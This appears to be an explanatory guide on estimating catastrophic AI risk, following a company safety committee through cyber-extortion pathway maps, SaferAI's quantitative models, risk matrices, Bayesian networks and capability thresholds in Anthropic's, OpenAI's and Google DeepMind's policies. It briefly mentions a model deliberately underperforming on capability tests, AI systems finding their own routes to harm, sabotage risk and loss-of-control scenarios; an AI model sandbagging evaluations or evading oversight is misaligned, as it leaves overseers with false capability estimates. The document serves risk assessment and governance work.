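| Order | Is it a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | Direct | Knock-on |

The answers suggest general kinds of safeguard. For example, intentional harm calls for checks on customers, while harm with many interacting causes calls for methods designed for complex systems. Each class also has a flowchart of one scenario, showing where more specific measures would go. For cyberattacks, these include limiting what the model can do, strengthening defences and limiting the damage afterward. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the measures come before a dangerous AI system exists. For gradual loss of control, most come later, because people want the generally useful AI that poses the hazard.

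Some of the labels are debatable. An extortion attack on a firm also hurts uninvolved customers and employees, so it is odd to label the harm as limited to those directly involved. The paper's text lists the order of gradual loss of control as variable, but its summary table lists it as first-order. These problems matter little if the committee uses the seven questions as prompts for an afternoon's discussion. But the maps cover one scenario per class and include no probabilities, so they cannot show which risk is largest or whether a release is safe enough.

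### Finding the step in dispute

The extortion pathway doesn't require a view on extinction. It ends when a firm stops work, which Ruth and Peter both want to prevent. Peter can add steps in which similar attacks reach power companies and governments and society fails to recover. Ruth can doubt all of those steps and still accept the first four.

Naming the steps also shows where Ruth and Peter disagree. Ruth might say that criminals already write good deceptive messages, so the model changes little at the entry step. Peter might agree but expect a large change at the next step, because gangs would no longer need a skilled intruder to move around inside a network. They can test this by giving beginners a practice network, letting half of them use the model, and comparing how far each group gets. The result could change someone's vote, even though it won't show whether AI will end the world.

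Ruth and Peter may be able to act before they agree on any numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. If Ruth and Peter both think that limits on suspicious accounts would help more than a filter for deceptive messages, the company can start with the limits.

Peter fairly complains that this method suits some risks better than others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that people who warn of a sudden AI takeover rarely spell out the physical route. They usually argue that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligence, and the paper had to borrow a fictional scenario for its flowchart. The number of boxes in a flowchart mostly reflects how familiar a route is, but a committee could easily draw twenty for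 extortion and three for loss of control, then conclude that extortion is the bigger danger.

### Where pathway maps go wrong

The most obvious danger is missing a route that nobody thought of. The extortion map begins with a criminal, so it leaves out events like the Hugging Face break-in, which began with a model its developer had not yet released. Jackson and colleagues warn that if the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk, the total is a lower bound. Such a total can still help compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

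If every new reviewer finds more routes, some are probably still missing. Two teams can estimate roughly how many by searching separately, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. If one team finds 20 routes and the other 15, with 10 on both lists, the overlap suggests about 30 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10), of which the teams have found 25. But assessors who have read the same papers will tend to find the same routes, which makes the estimate too low. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that their prepared lists may fix people's attention on familiar categories, and that no current method fully deals with unknown unknowns. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category should therefore stay on the map, even after a thorough search.

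A thorough search produces too many scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework lists about 60 aspects, which makes roughly 1,800 pairs to check for interactions. Their recommended protocol for a standard assessment works mainly with ten broader groups, which have only 45 pairs. Even so, they warn that a full assessment may take too long for an urgent decision. Extra detail can also be misleading. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that elaborate diagrams would look accurate while being based on guesses. A sensible rule is to stop dividing a step when no available evidence could distinguish its parts.

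The committee then has to choose which routes to study first. Minimal cut sets help, since a harm that needs only two things to go wrong usually deserves attention before one that needs six. Wisakanto and colleagues also start with the routes that look most severe, but this could reopen the argument about extinction, because Peter would rank his worst fears first. The simplest solution might be to let Ruth and Peter each choose half of the routes.

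Vivid stories can also distort estimates of risk. Touzet and colleagues note that people judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind, so an expert may give too much weight to a recent disaster or a much-discussed theory. Detail makes this worse, because each added step makes a story more convincing but less probable. If each of five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. Assessors can check for this error by asking experts separately how likely the detailed story is and how likely the broader event that includes it is. The story can't be likelier than the event, so an expert who rates it higher has made a mistake.

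Sceptics also make a mistake when they use the same arithmetic to dismiss a harm altogether, because a harm can have many routes. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 26%. Wisakanto and colleagues' summary report shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group. This prevents an average from hiding a serious route, but ten modest routes to one harm may look no worse than a single route. The accompanying table counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood, so it helps to read both.

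Finally, both people and AI systems adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a risk model that treats each deceptive message as an independent attempt. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model underestimates the chance that they eventually get in. AI systems may also find their own routes to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

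One warning sign is a safeguard that keeps passing the same test after real attackers have moved to another route. In the fault tree above, a firm that fixes every known flaw has blocked only one branch of an OR gate, and criminals can switch to deceptive messages. Safeguards that every route has to pass, such as the backups, are harder to avoid, though attackers will look for ways round those too. Testers should therefore know what the safeguards are and be allowed many attempts to beat them.

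Assessors can include in the map how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time, but Jackson and colleagues caution that this adds many uncertain quantities. Assessors can instead keep the map simple and redraw it often. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major update to the model, a newly discovered exploit or a fixed date, and making a named person responsible for starting it. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

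## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

The extortion map shows Ruth and Peter how criminals might use their company's model against mid-sized firms, but not whether the extra attacks would cost $1 million a year or $1 billion. That difference could easily decide the vote. Nobody has records of attacks that used an unreleased model, so the committee has to build its estimate from smaller quantities that someone can measure or at least sensibly guess.

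The most developed method for this comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it in six steps, with cyberattacks as their main example. For one kind of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

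### The extortion example with numbers

All the figures in this table are invented. One column is for criminals without AI, and the other is for criminals who can use everything the company's model can do.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of spreading, once in | 0.25 | 0.25 |
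| Chance of stopping the firm's work, once spread | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (the three chances multiplied) | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | about $328 million |

The total more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than half, because the factors are multiplied together (1.3 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 is about 3.28). The uplift is about $228 million a year.

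The committee can also work out how much each factor contributes to the rise. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. Extra attempts account for 34%, the better chance of success for 28%, extra groups for 22% and greater damage for 15%. Limits on suspicious accounts therefore look worthwhile. If they kept each group to 20 attempts a year, expected harm would fall from $328 million to about $218 million.

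To account for other safeguards, the estimate needs another factor, the chance that criminals get past the model's refusals. If that chance were 60%, the uplift would be about $137 million instead of $228 million. Ruth and Peter may well disagree about the 60%, but the company can pay people to attack its safeguards and see how often they succeed.

### Where the numbers come from

The six steps are a way of replacing invented figures with defensible ones.

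1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack. This could give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible, mostly familiar from past attacks, and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the four factors in the equation, with the chance of success split into steps. Murray and colleagues leave out any step that attackers could fail without losing the whole attack. Finer steps make each question easier to answer, but an expert who hears a broad question can allow for methods that a detailed breakdown misses.
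3. Estimate the baseline. Most values come from past rates and incident reports, and a specialist reviews them. To test the review, Murray and colleagues gave one specialist 12 probabilities, three of them false and with false reasons attached. He challenged all three. This step will get harder, as Jackson and colleagues point out, because criminals are making AI part of their ordinary work and records of attacks without it will become scarce.
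4. Choose indicators, meaning something measurable about the AI model that bears on each parameter. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Trials that compare people with and without AI give better evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts consider a benchmark task and answer a question like this: if this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, how likely are criminals with that AI to get into the firm's network? They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test score to probability.
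6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the result is a spread of possible totals.

Step 5 uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from experts. SaferAI uses a modified Delphi study, in which the experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. For each parameter, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

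The range of an expert's estimate affects the average as well as the uncertainty. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from one attack is $1 million, and the limits of the fitted range are $0.4 million and $4 million. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues take the mean to be (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, which is $1.4 million. Multiplying everyone's best guesses together would leave out that extra $0.4 million, and the corresponding adjustment for every other lopsided range.

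### From a test score to a probability

The method is weakest at step 5, because no data connect success at security puzzles with success at crime. SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. They measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

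For each Cybench task, the experts estimated how likely a crime group would be to create working malicious software with help from an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. They started from a 25% chance without AI. On average, they put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks.

These figures come from only five experts. Seven answered all the questions, but the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood them. The experts had worked in two groups, which reached quite different conclusions. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. The higher group reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so an AI that could solve such a puzzle would help them a lot. The lower group thought that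 building real malicious software is much messier than solving a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

The members of each group had talked to each other, so the five answers are closer to two independent opinions. But the study did show that the disagreement is about whether results on competition puzzles predict what criminals can do. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles won't settle this but trials with real people might.

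### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied all six steps to nine kinds of attack. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a second benchmark made up of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It graded attackers on a scale from the think tank RAND, where 1 is an amateur and 5 is one of the most capable states.

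| Attack | Attacker's level | Estimated harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 1 | Higher (the largest relative rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing login details to sell | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Extortion of a small firm | 3 | Higher |
| Extortion of a large firm | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
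| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but this result mostly reflects a language model's estimates. Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, the extortion of a small firm. The researchers approached 43 specialists for this, of whom nine took part, and each had to make about 50 estimates twice. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts by instructing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security specialists. One human specialist checked the simulated experts' uplift figures for implausible values.

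The two decreases in estimated harm look doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, so the estimated harm could fall even if AI changed nothing.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was the largest contributor in the invented extortion example but in none of these scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police. A company that limited suspicious accounts based on the invented figures might be addressing the wrong factor.

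The human experts' estimates varied most for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and much less for probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. The spread in quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Two answers suggest that the task was confusing as well as uncertain. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same value for every level of AI ability.

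For the extortion of a small firm, the researchers could compare the human and simulated experts directly. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying all the estimates together sometimes gave an increase in total harm more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the simulated ones. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

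*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared similar simulated panels with the human panel from the malicious software study. The largest gap was on a puzzle where the language models put the chance of success at 51–61%, while the humans put it at 30–39%. Simulated experts' estimates are therefore not always too low, so the committee can't correct them simply by raising them.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help show which risks and safeguards deserve attention first. That seems fair for the small-firm scenario, where estimates from both people and language models showed an increase. A ranking of all nine scenarios is harder to rely on, since the simulated experts' errors may be larger for some attacks than for others.

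### Cyber capability since the estimates

In October 2025, Murray and colleagues ran simulations that took the best AI scores to be 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI models have improved a great deal since then. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts.

The institute has also had to revise its estimate of the trend. It measures the length of the security tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5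 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

Later models could do more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested attacks on real software and hardware and found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group. On CyScenarioBench, another test in the same assessment, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower, well-defined tasks at least once.

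The column for late 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the models a committee would consider now. Murray and colleagues also estimated the harm from an AI that could solve the hardest tasks they had chosen from the two benchmarks, and those estimates are probably a better guide. But their scale stops there, so it doesn't distinguish models that can carry out a whole attack by themselves. SaferAI is working on adding simulated networks and incident records to its indicators. Until that work is done, Ruth and Peter can keep the risk model's structure but need new evidence and estimates to put into it.

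### What an average leaves out

Suppose another release has a 90% chance of causing $100 million of damage in a year and a 10% chance of causing $2 billion. Its expected harm is $290 million (0.9 × $100 million + 0.1 × $2 billion), which is less than the $328 million in the extortion example. But it has a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage, which might be almost impossible in the extortion example if the $328 million is the total from hundreds of small, separate attacks. Someone who has to keep an insurance fund solvent, or a hospital open, would have good reason to prefer the release with the higher expected harm.

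The exceedance probability is the chance that harm in a given period goes above a stated amount. A full distribution shows this probability for every amount, as a curve. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to keep that curve, and the Monte Carlo results look like such a curve.

The distributions in the two SaferAI papers show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. The experts might be quite sure that the average is below $1 billion and still expect an occasional year with far more than that.

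Rare, very large attacks are easy to miss for the same reason. The extortion example has 273 successful attacks a year with AI (130 × 30 × 7%). Suppose one in a thousand of these spreads through software that thousands of firms share and costs an extra $500 million. This would add about $137 million to the expected annual harm, with about a 24% chance of at least one such attack each year. An expert who pictured a typical attack when estimating the damage would leave out this extra harm. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the total when a few events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

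### Broad bands

The evidence may not support such precise calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact figures by placing each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, many of which span roughly a factor of ten. They then use a table called a risk matrix to combine the two bands into one of ten risk levels. To estimate the likelihood, an assessor multiplies the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows from the misuse.

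An assessor can fill in many bands in the time one Delphi study takes. Bands also suit the evidence, since human and simulated experts can differ more than tenfold on the same question. Ruth and Peter might agree that an attack would cost between $10 million and $100 million even if they could not agree on a single figure.

The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox showed that a typical matrix can reliably rank only a small share of pairs of risks and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. In an invented case, two risks have losses in the same band, $100 million to $1 billion, but their likelihoods fall on either side of a 1% boundary.

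| | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9% | $900 million | $8.1 million | 0.1% to 1% |
| Risk B | 1.1% | $110 million | $1.2 million | 1% to 10% |

The matrix would rate B above A, although A's expected loss is nearly seven times as large. Cox found that the problem is worst when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. In that case a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Many of the risks a safety committee compares follow this pattern, ranging from frequent fraud to rare catastrophes.

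Bands can also hide the effect of a release. In the extortion example, at least one successful attack a year is practically certain with or without AI. The damage per success stays in the $1 million to $10 million band, and even the total stays in the $100 million to $1 billion band. The matrix would therefore show no change, although the release more than triples the expected harm.

Narrower bands would help, but they require better evidence, which removes much of the method's appeal. Bands seem most useful for deciding which of fifty scenarios to study properly. They are too coarse for comparing a full release with a restricted one.

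### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another shows that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Each node has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to 100%. A node with incoming arrows also has a table of those probabilities for each combination of its causes' states.

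The main advantage is that one new piece of evidence updates every estimate connected to it. In the extortion example, criminals who got into a network had a 25% chance of spreading through it. Suppose that chance depends on whether the model helps beginners find their way around a network. The committee thinks there is a 25% chance that it does. If it does, criminals spread 40% of the time, and if it doesn't, 20% of the time. The average is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20%, or 25%, as before.

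The company then runs the trial with beginners on a practice network, and those with the model get much further. The committee had judged that such a result was 80% likely if the model really helps and 20% likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it helps:

(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%

The chance of spreading rises from 25% to about 31%, and expected harm from $328 million to about $412 million a year. If the beginners with the model had done no better, and the committee had judged that result to be 20% and 80% likely respectively, expected harm would have fallen to about $282 million. The committee can also use this calculation to decide in advance whether the trial is worth paying for. If neither result could bring expected harm near the level at which someone would change their vote, the money would be better spent on another test.

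Analysts can also use a network to work backwards from an outcome to its most likely causes, and to find which node most affects the total. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with labels like high, medium and low, which people interpret differently and which can't show small changes in what a model can do. They consider fault trees too static for systems that keep changing, and they note that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data. Murray and colleagues, however, combine the three methods. They run Monte Carlo simulations on Bayesian networks that contain pieces of fault trees, and they use experts' ranges where they have no historical data.

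Researchers already use Bayesian networks for other rare accidents, such as ship collisions. The networks' main drawback is the amount of information they need. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs a table with 32 rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attacks leading firms to improve their defences, which then leads criminals to change how they attack. Someone also has to keep updating the network's structure and numbers. For now, Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to build small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

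### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, meaning that a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another more likely. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified" in their workshop report. For example, an AI that is better than expected at finding flaws would probably raise several factors at once.

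Suppose the figures for criminals with AI were averages of answers from two experts, one who thinks the model adds nothing and one who thinks it helps with almost everything.

| | Sceptical expert | Worried expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 160 | 130 |
| Attempts per group | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.4 million | $1.2 million |
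| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $806 million | $453 million |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, expected harm is the average of $100 million and $806 million, or $453 million. Multiplying the averages in the first four rows gives only $328 million, because it treats the factors as if they varied separately, when they are all low together or all high together. The $328 million figure also corresponds to a moderate outcome that neither expert expects.

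SaferAI's method avoids this mistake. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a worried expert's high estimates stay together. The experts also estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous step succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

Murray and colleagues leave other links out of their model. For example, a higher chance of success might attract more attackers, which would make their totals too low. But firms that suffer more attacks may improve their backups, which would make the totals too high. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

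The most worrying link between the estimates is an error they could all share. If the testers failed to bring out everything the AI model can do, or the model deliberately did badly on the tests, every figure based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of this would outweigh every other parameter if their risk models included it. More simulations wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all start from the same scores.

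Statisticians can add links between factors, but someone has to estimate each link. Four factors have six pairs, and ten have 45. It is simpler to calculate a few complete cases, such as one where the AI helps criminals very little and one where it helps them with everything, and give each a probability. The committee would then see both the $100 million and the $806 million instead of one figure in between.

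### Asking for the total instead

Perhaps the committee could skip the factors and estimate the total harm directly. In the comments on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien suggested showing experts the AI model, telling them everything it can do, and asking how much damage it will cause in a year. He guessed that this would be more accurate than multiplying dozens of small estimates. Experts who think about the total can allow for whatever matters most, including things a fixed formula can leave out, such as defenders using the same AI to find flaws, criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack, or governments stepping in once losses mount.

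SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that groups agree on them more readily. Fabien reasonably doubted the second reason. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about the formula that combines the answers, and SaferAI chose that formula. Agreement on the narrow questions could therefore make the result look more widely accepted than it is. SaferAI answered that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions at least ensure they are discussing the same one.

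Some evidence supports breaking the question up. SaferAI cites a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which detailed questions gave better estimates than a single overall one. SaferAI admits that these studies are old and may not apply to AI. It hopes to compare both approaches using the same kind of experts but hasn't yet had the time or money, so nobody knows which is more accurate for AI risk.

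The committee can't work out from a single total which safeguard would reduce it. In the small-firm extortion scenario, the human experts' estimates implied that criminals without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at moving through the network, while criminals using the AI of late 2025 fail more often at moving through the network. A firm could use this to decide where to spend its security budget, even if the estimate of total damage were badly wrong.

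Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1975 American regulators published the first systematic study of reactor risk to use probabilities. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures people had worried about. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with faults of that sort.

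It would be sensible for the experts to write down a total before they see the formula, then estimate the factors and compare the two. If their first answers are around $900 million and the factors multiply to $328 million, the committee should ask what the experts had in mind that the formula leaves out. They may have been thinking of an attack that spreads through shared software, which belongs in the risk model, or their first answers may have been inflated by recent news.

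## Setting capability thresholds and testing models against them

A full estimate of yearly harm takes more expert time than a company can spend on every model. Most leading developers therefore rely on capability thresholds and promise to add safeguards if a model reaches one.

Anthropic (2026) calls such promises "if-then" commitments, and it built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around them in September 2023. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The company called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 mainly guarded against people with limited resources who wanted chemical or biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

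Ruth and Peter can use the same form. Before the trial with beginners on a practice network, they might agree that if beginners with the model reach the main server at least twice as often as beginners without it, the company will release the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Ruth can sign because she expects the model to fall short of that threshold, and Peter can sign because he expects the model to meet it. They don't have to agree on expected harm, and either of them will find it awkward to change the rule once the results are in.

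### The thresholds at three companies

The Anthropic column below follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each kind of risk. Google DeepMind's thresholds come from its September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon; separately, replaces scarce world-class experts in developing a new one | High: gives novices real help with a known threat. Critical: lets an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
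| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: does the same to hardened targets without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI |

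Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its capability thresholds, so applying them requires some estimate of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly define theirs by what a model can do, which is easier to test but doesn't establish how much harm would follow.

The gap in Anthropic's column is surprising, because the extortion attacks that Ruth and Peter have been studying would not trigger any of Anthropic's thresholds, however good the model became at them. Williams and Freund note that version 3 dropped its references to cyber operations without explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may now think such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. This would fit the company's very high bar for calling something catastrophic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument but finds the exclusion odd, and thinks the company has to deal with cyber risk in practice anyway.

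The thresholds in all three columns depend on imprecise words like "significantly" and "substantially". Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two people could therefore accept the same threshold and test scores and still disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

### The zone of ambiguity

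In February 2026, two and a half years after its first policy on capability thresholds, Anthropic reported that the levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

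An easy written test is useful mainly while models still fail it, as some invented figures show. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could really help a beginner make a weapon. A model that could help would pass the test 95% of the time, but one that couldn't would still pass 80% of the time, because the test mostly asks for textbook knowledge. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the 30% to about 10%, while a pass raises it to only about 34%.

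Harder tests are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Slow testing is also a problem for the company's threshold for new weapons. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both automated and human-run tests and concluded that the model fell below that threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, pointed out that the assessment relied heavily on the tests that need a lot of human work. As far as it knew, the newest automated test for this threshold was from May 2026, for an earlier model.

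Anthropic assumed the worse case and switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. That seems sensible when the protections aren't too burdensome. In effect, the rule became "if we can't show that the model lacks this ability, we add the safeguard". Ruth could accept that for a filter on biology questions, because an unnecessary filter does little damage. She would be much less willing to accept it for a safeguard that delayed every release by a year.

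The approach has also done little to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped to build consensus when a model crossed a threshold by showing its evidence to governments and rivals and asking them to act too, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen. A company has a weak case for telling its competitors to spend money on the problem if it doesn't know whether its own model is dangerous.

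### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also says some safeguards may be beyond any single company, citing a RAND finding that the strongest level of security for model weights is not currently possible.

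Anthropic still has some firm obligations. It says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for biology, and it now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its other safety goals are in a public roadmap, and it describes them as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company marked as complete its goal of developing an automated way to search for weaknesses in its biology filters. It had compared this method with the findings of its paid outside testers.

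Williams and Freund published their assessment on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, though the views are their own. They disliked the update at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after finding that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where rivals didn't take similar precautions. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would have broken.

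They also describe an incentive problem that would affect any if-then rule. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive safeguard or a pause, the people who run the tests have a reason not to declare it, and stricter consequences make that reason stronger. Weakening the consequences relieves the pressure but also removes much of what Peter wanted from the rule.

Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had by then promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models, so the change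 did not end all scrutiny of them. But someone who already distrusted the company could easily conclude that it had raised the threshold because a model was about to reach it.

A company also has to keep its safeguards switched on after a threshold has triggered them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover the company's contractors for 11 months. The contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models in that time. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A committee that had checked only whether the filters existed would have missed the problem.

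### A threshold met by forecast

The new AI research threshold was soon in dispute as well. One way to meet it is for AI progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that speed would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

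METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's evidence on this threshold more than once. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low. Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would produce about a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. No measurement of AI progress is anywhere near precise enough to distinguish these gains.

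METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning. Whether a model has crossed the threshold is therefore a separate question from whether it is dangerous, and the committee needs to know which one it is answering.

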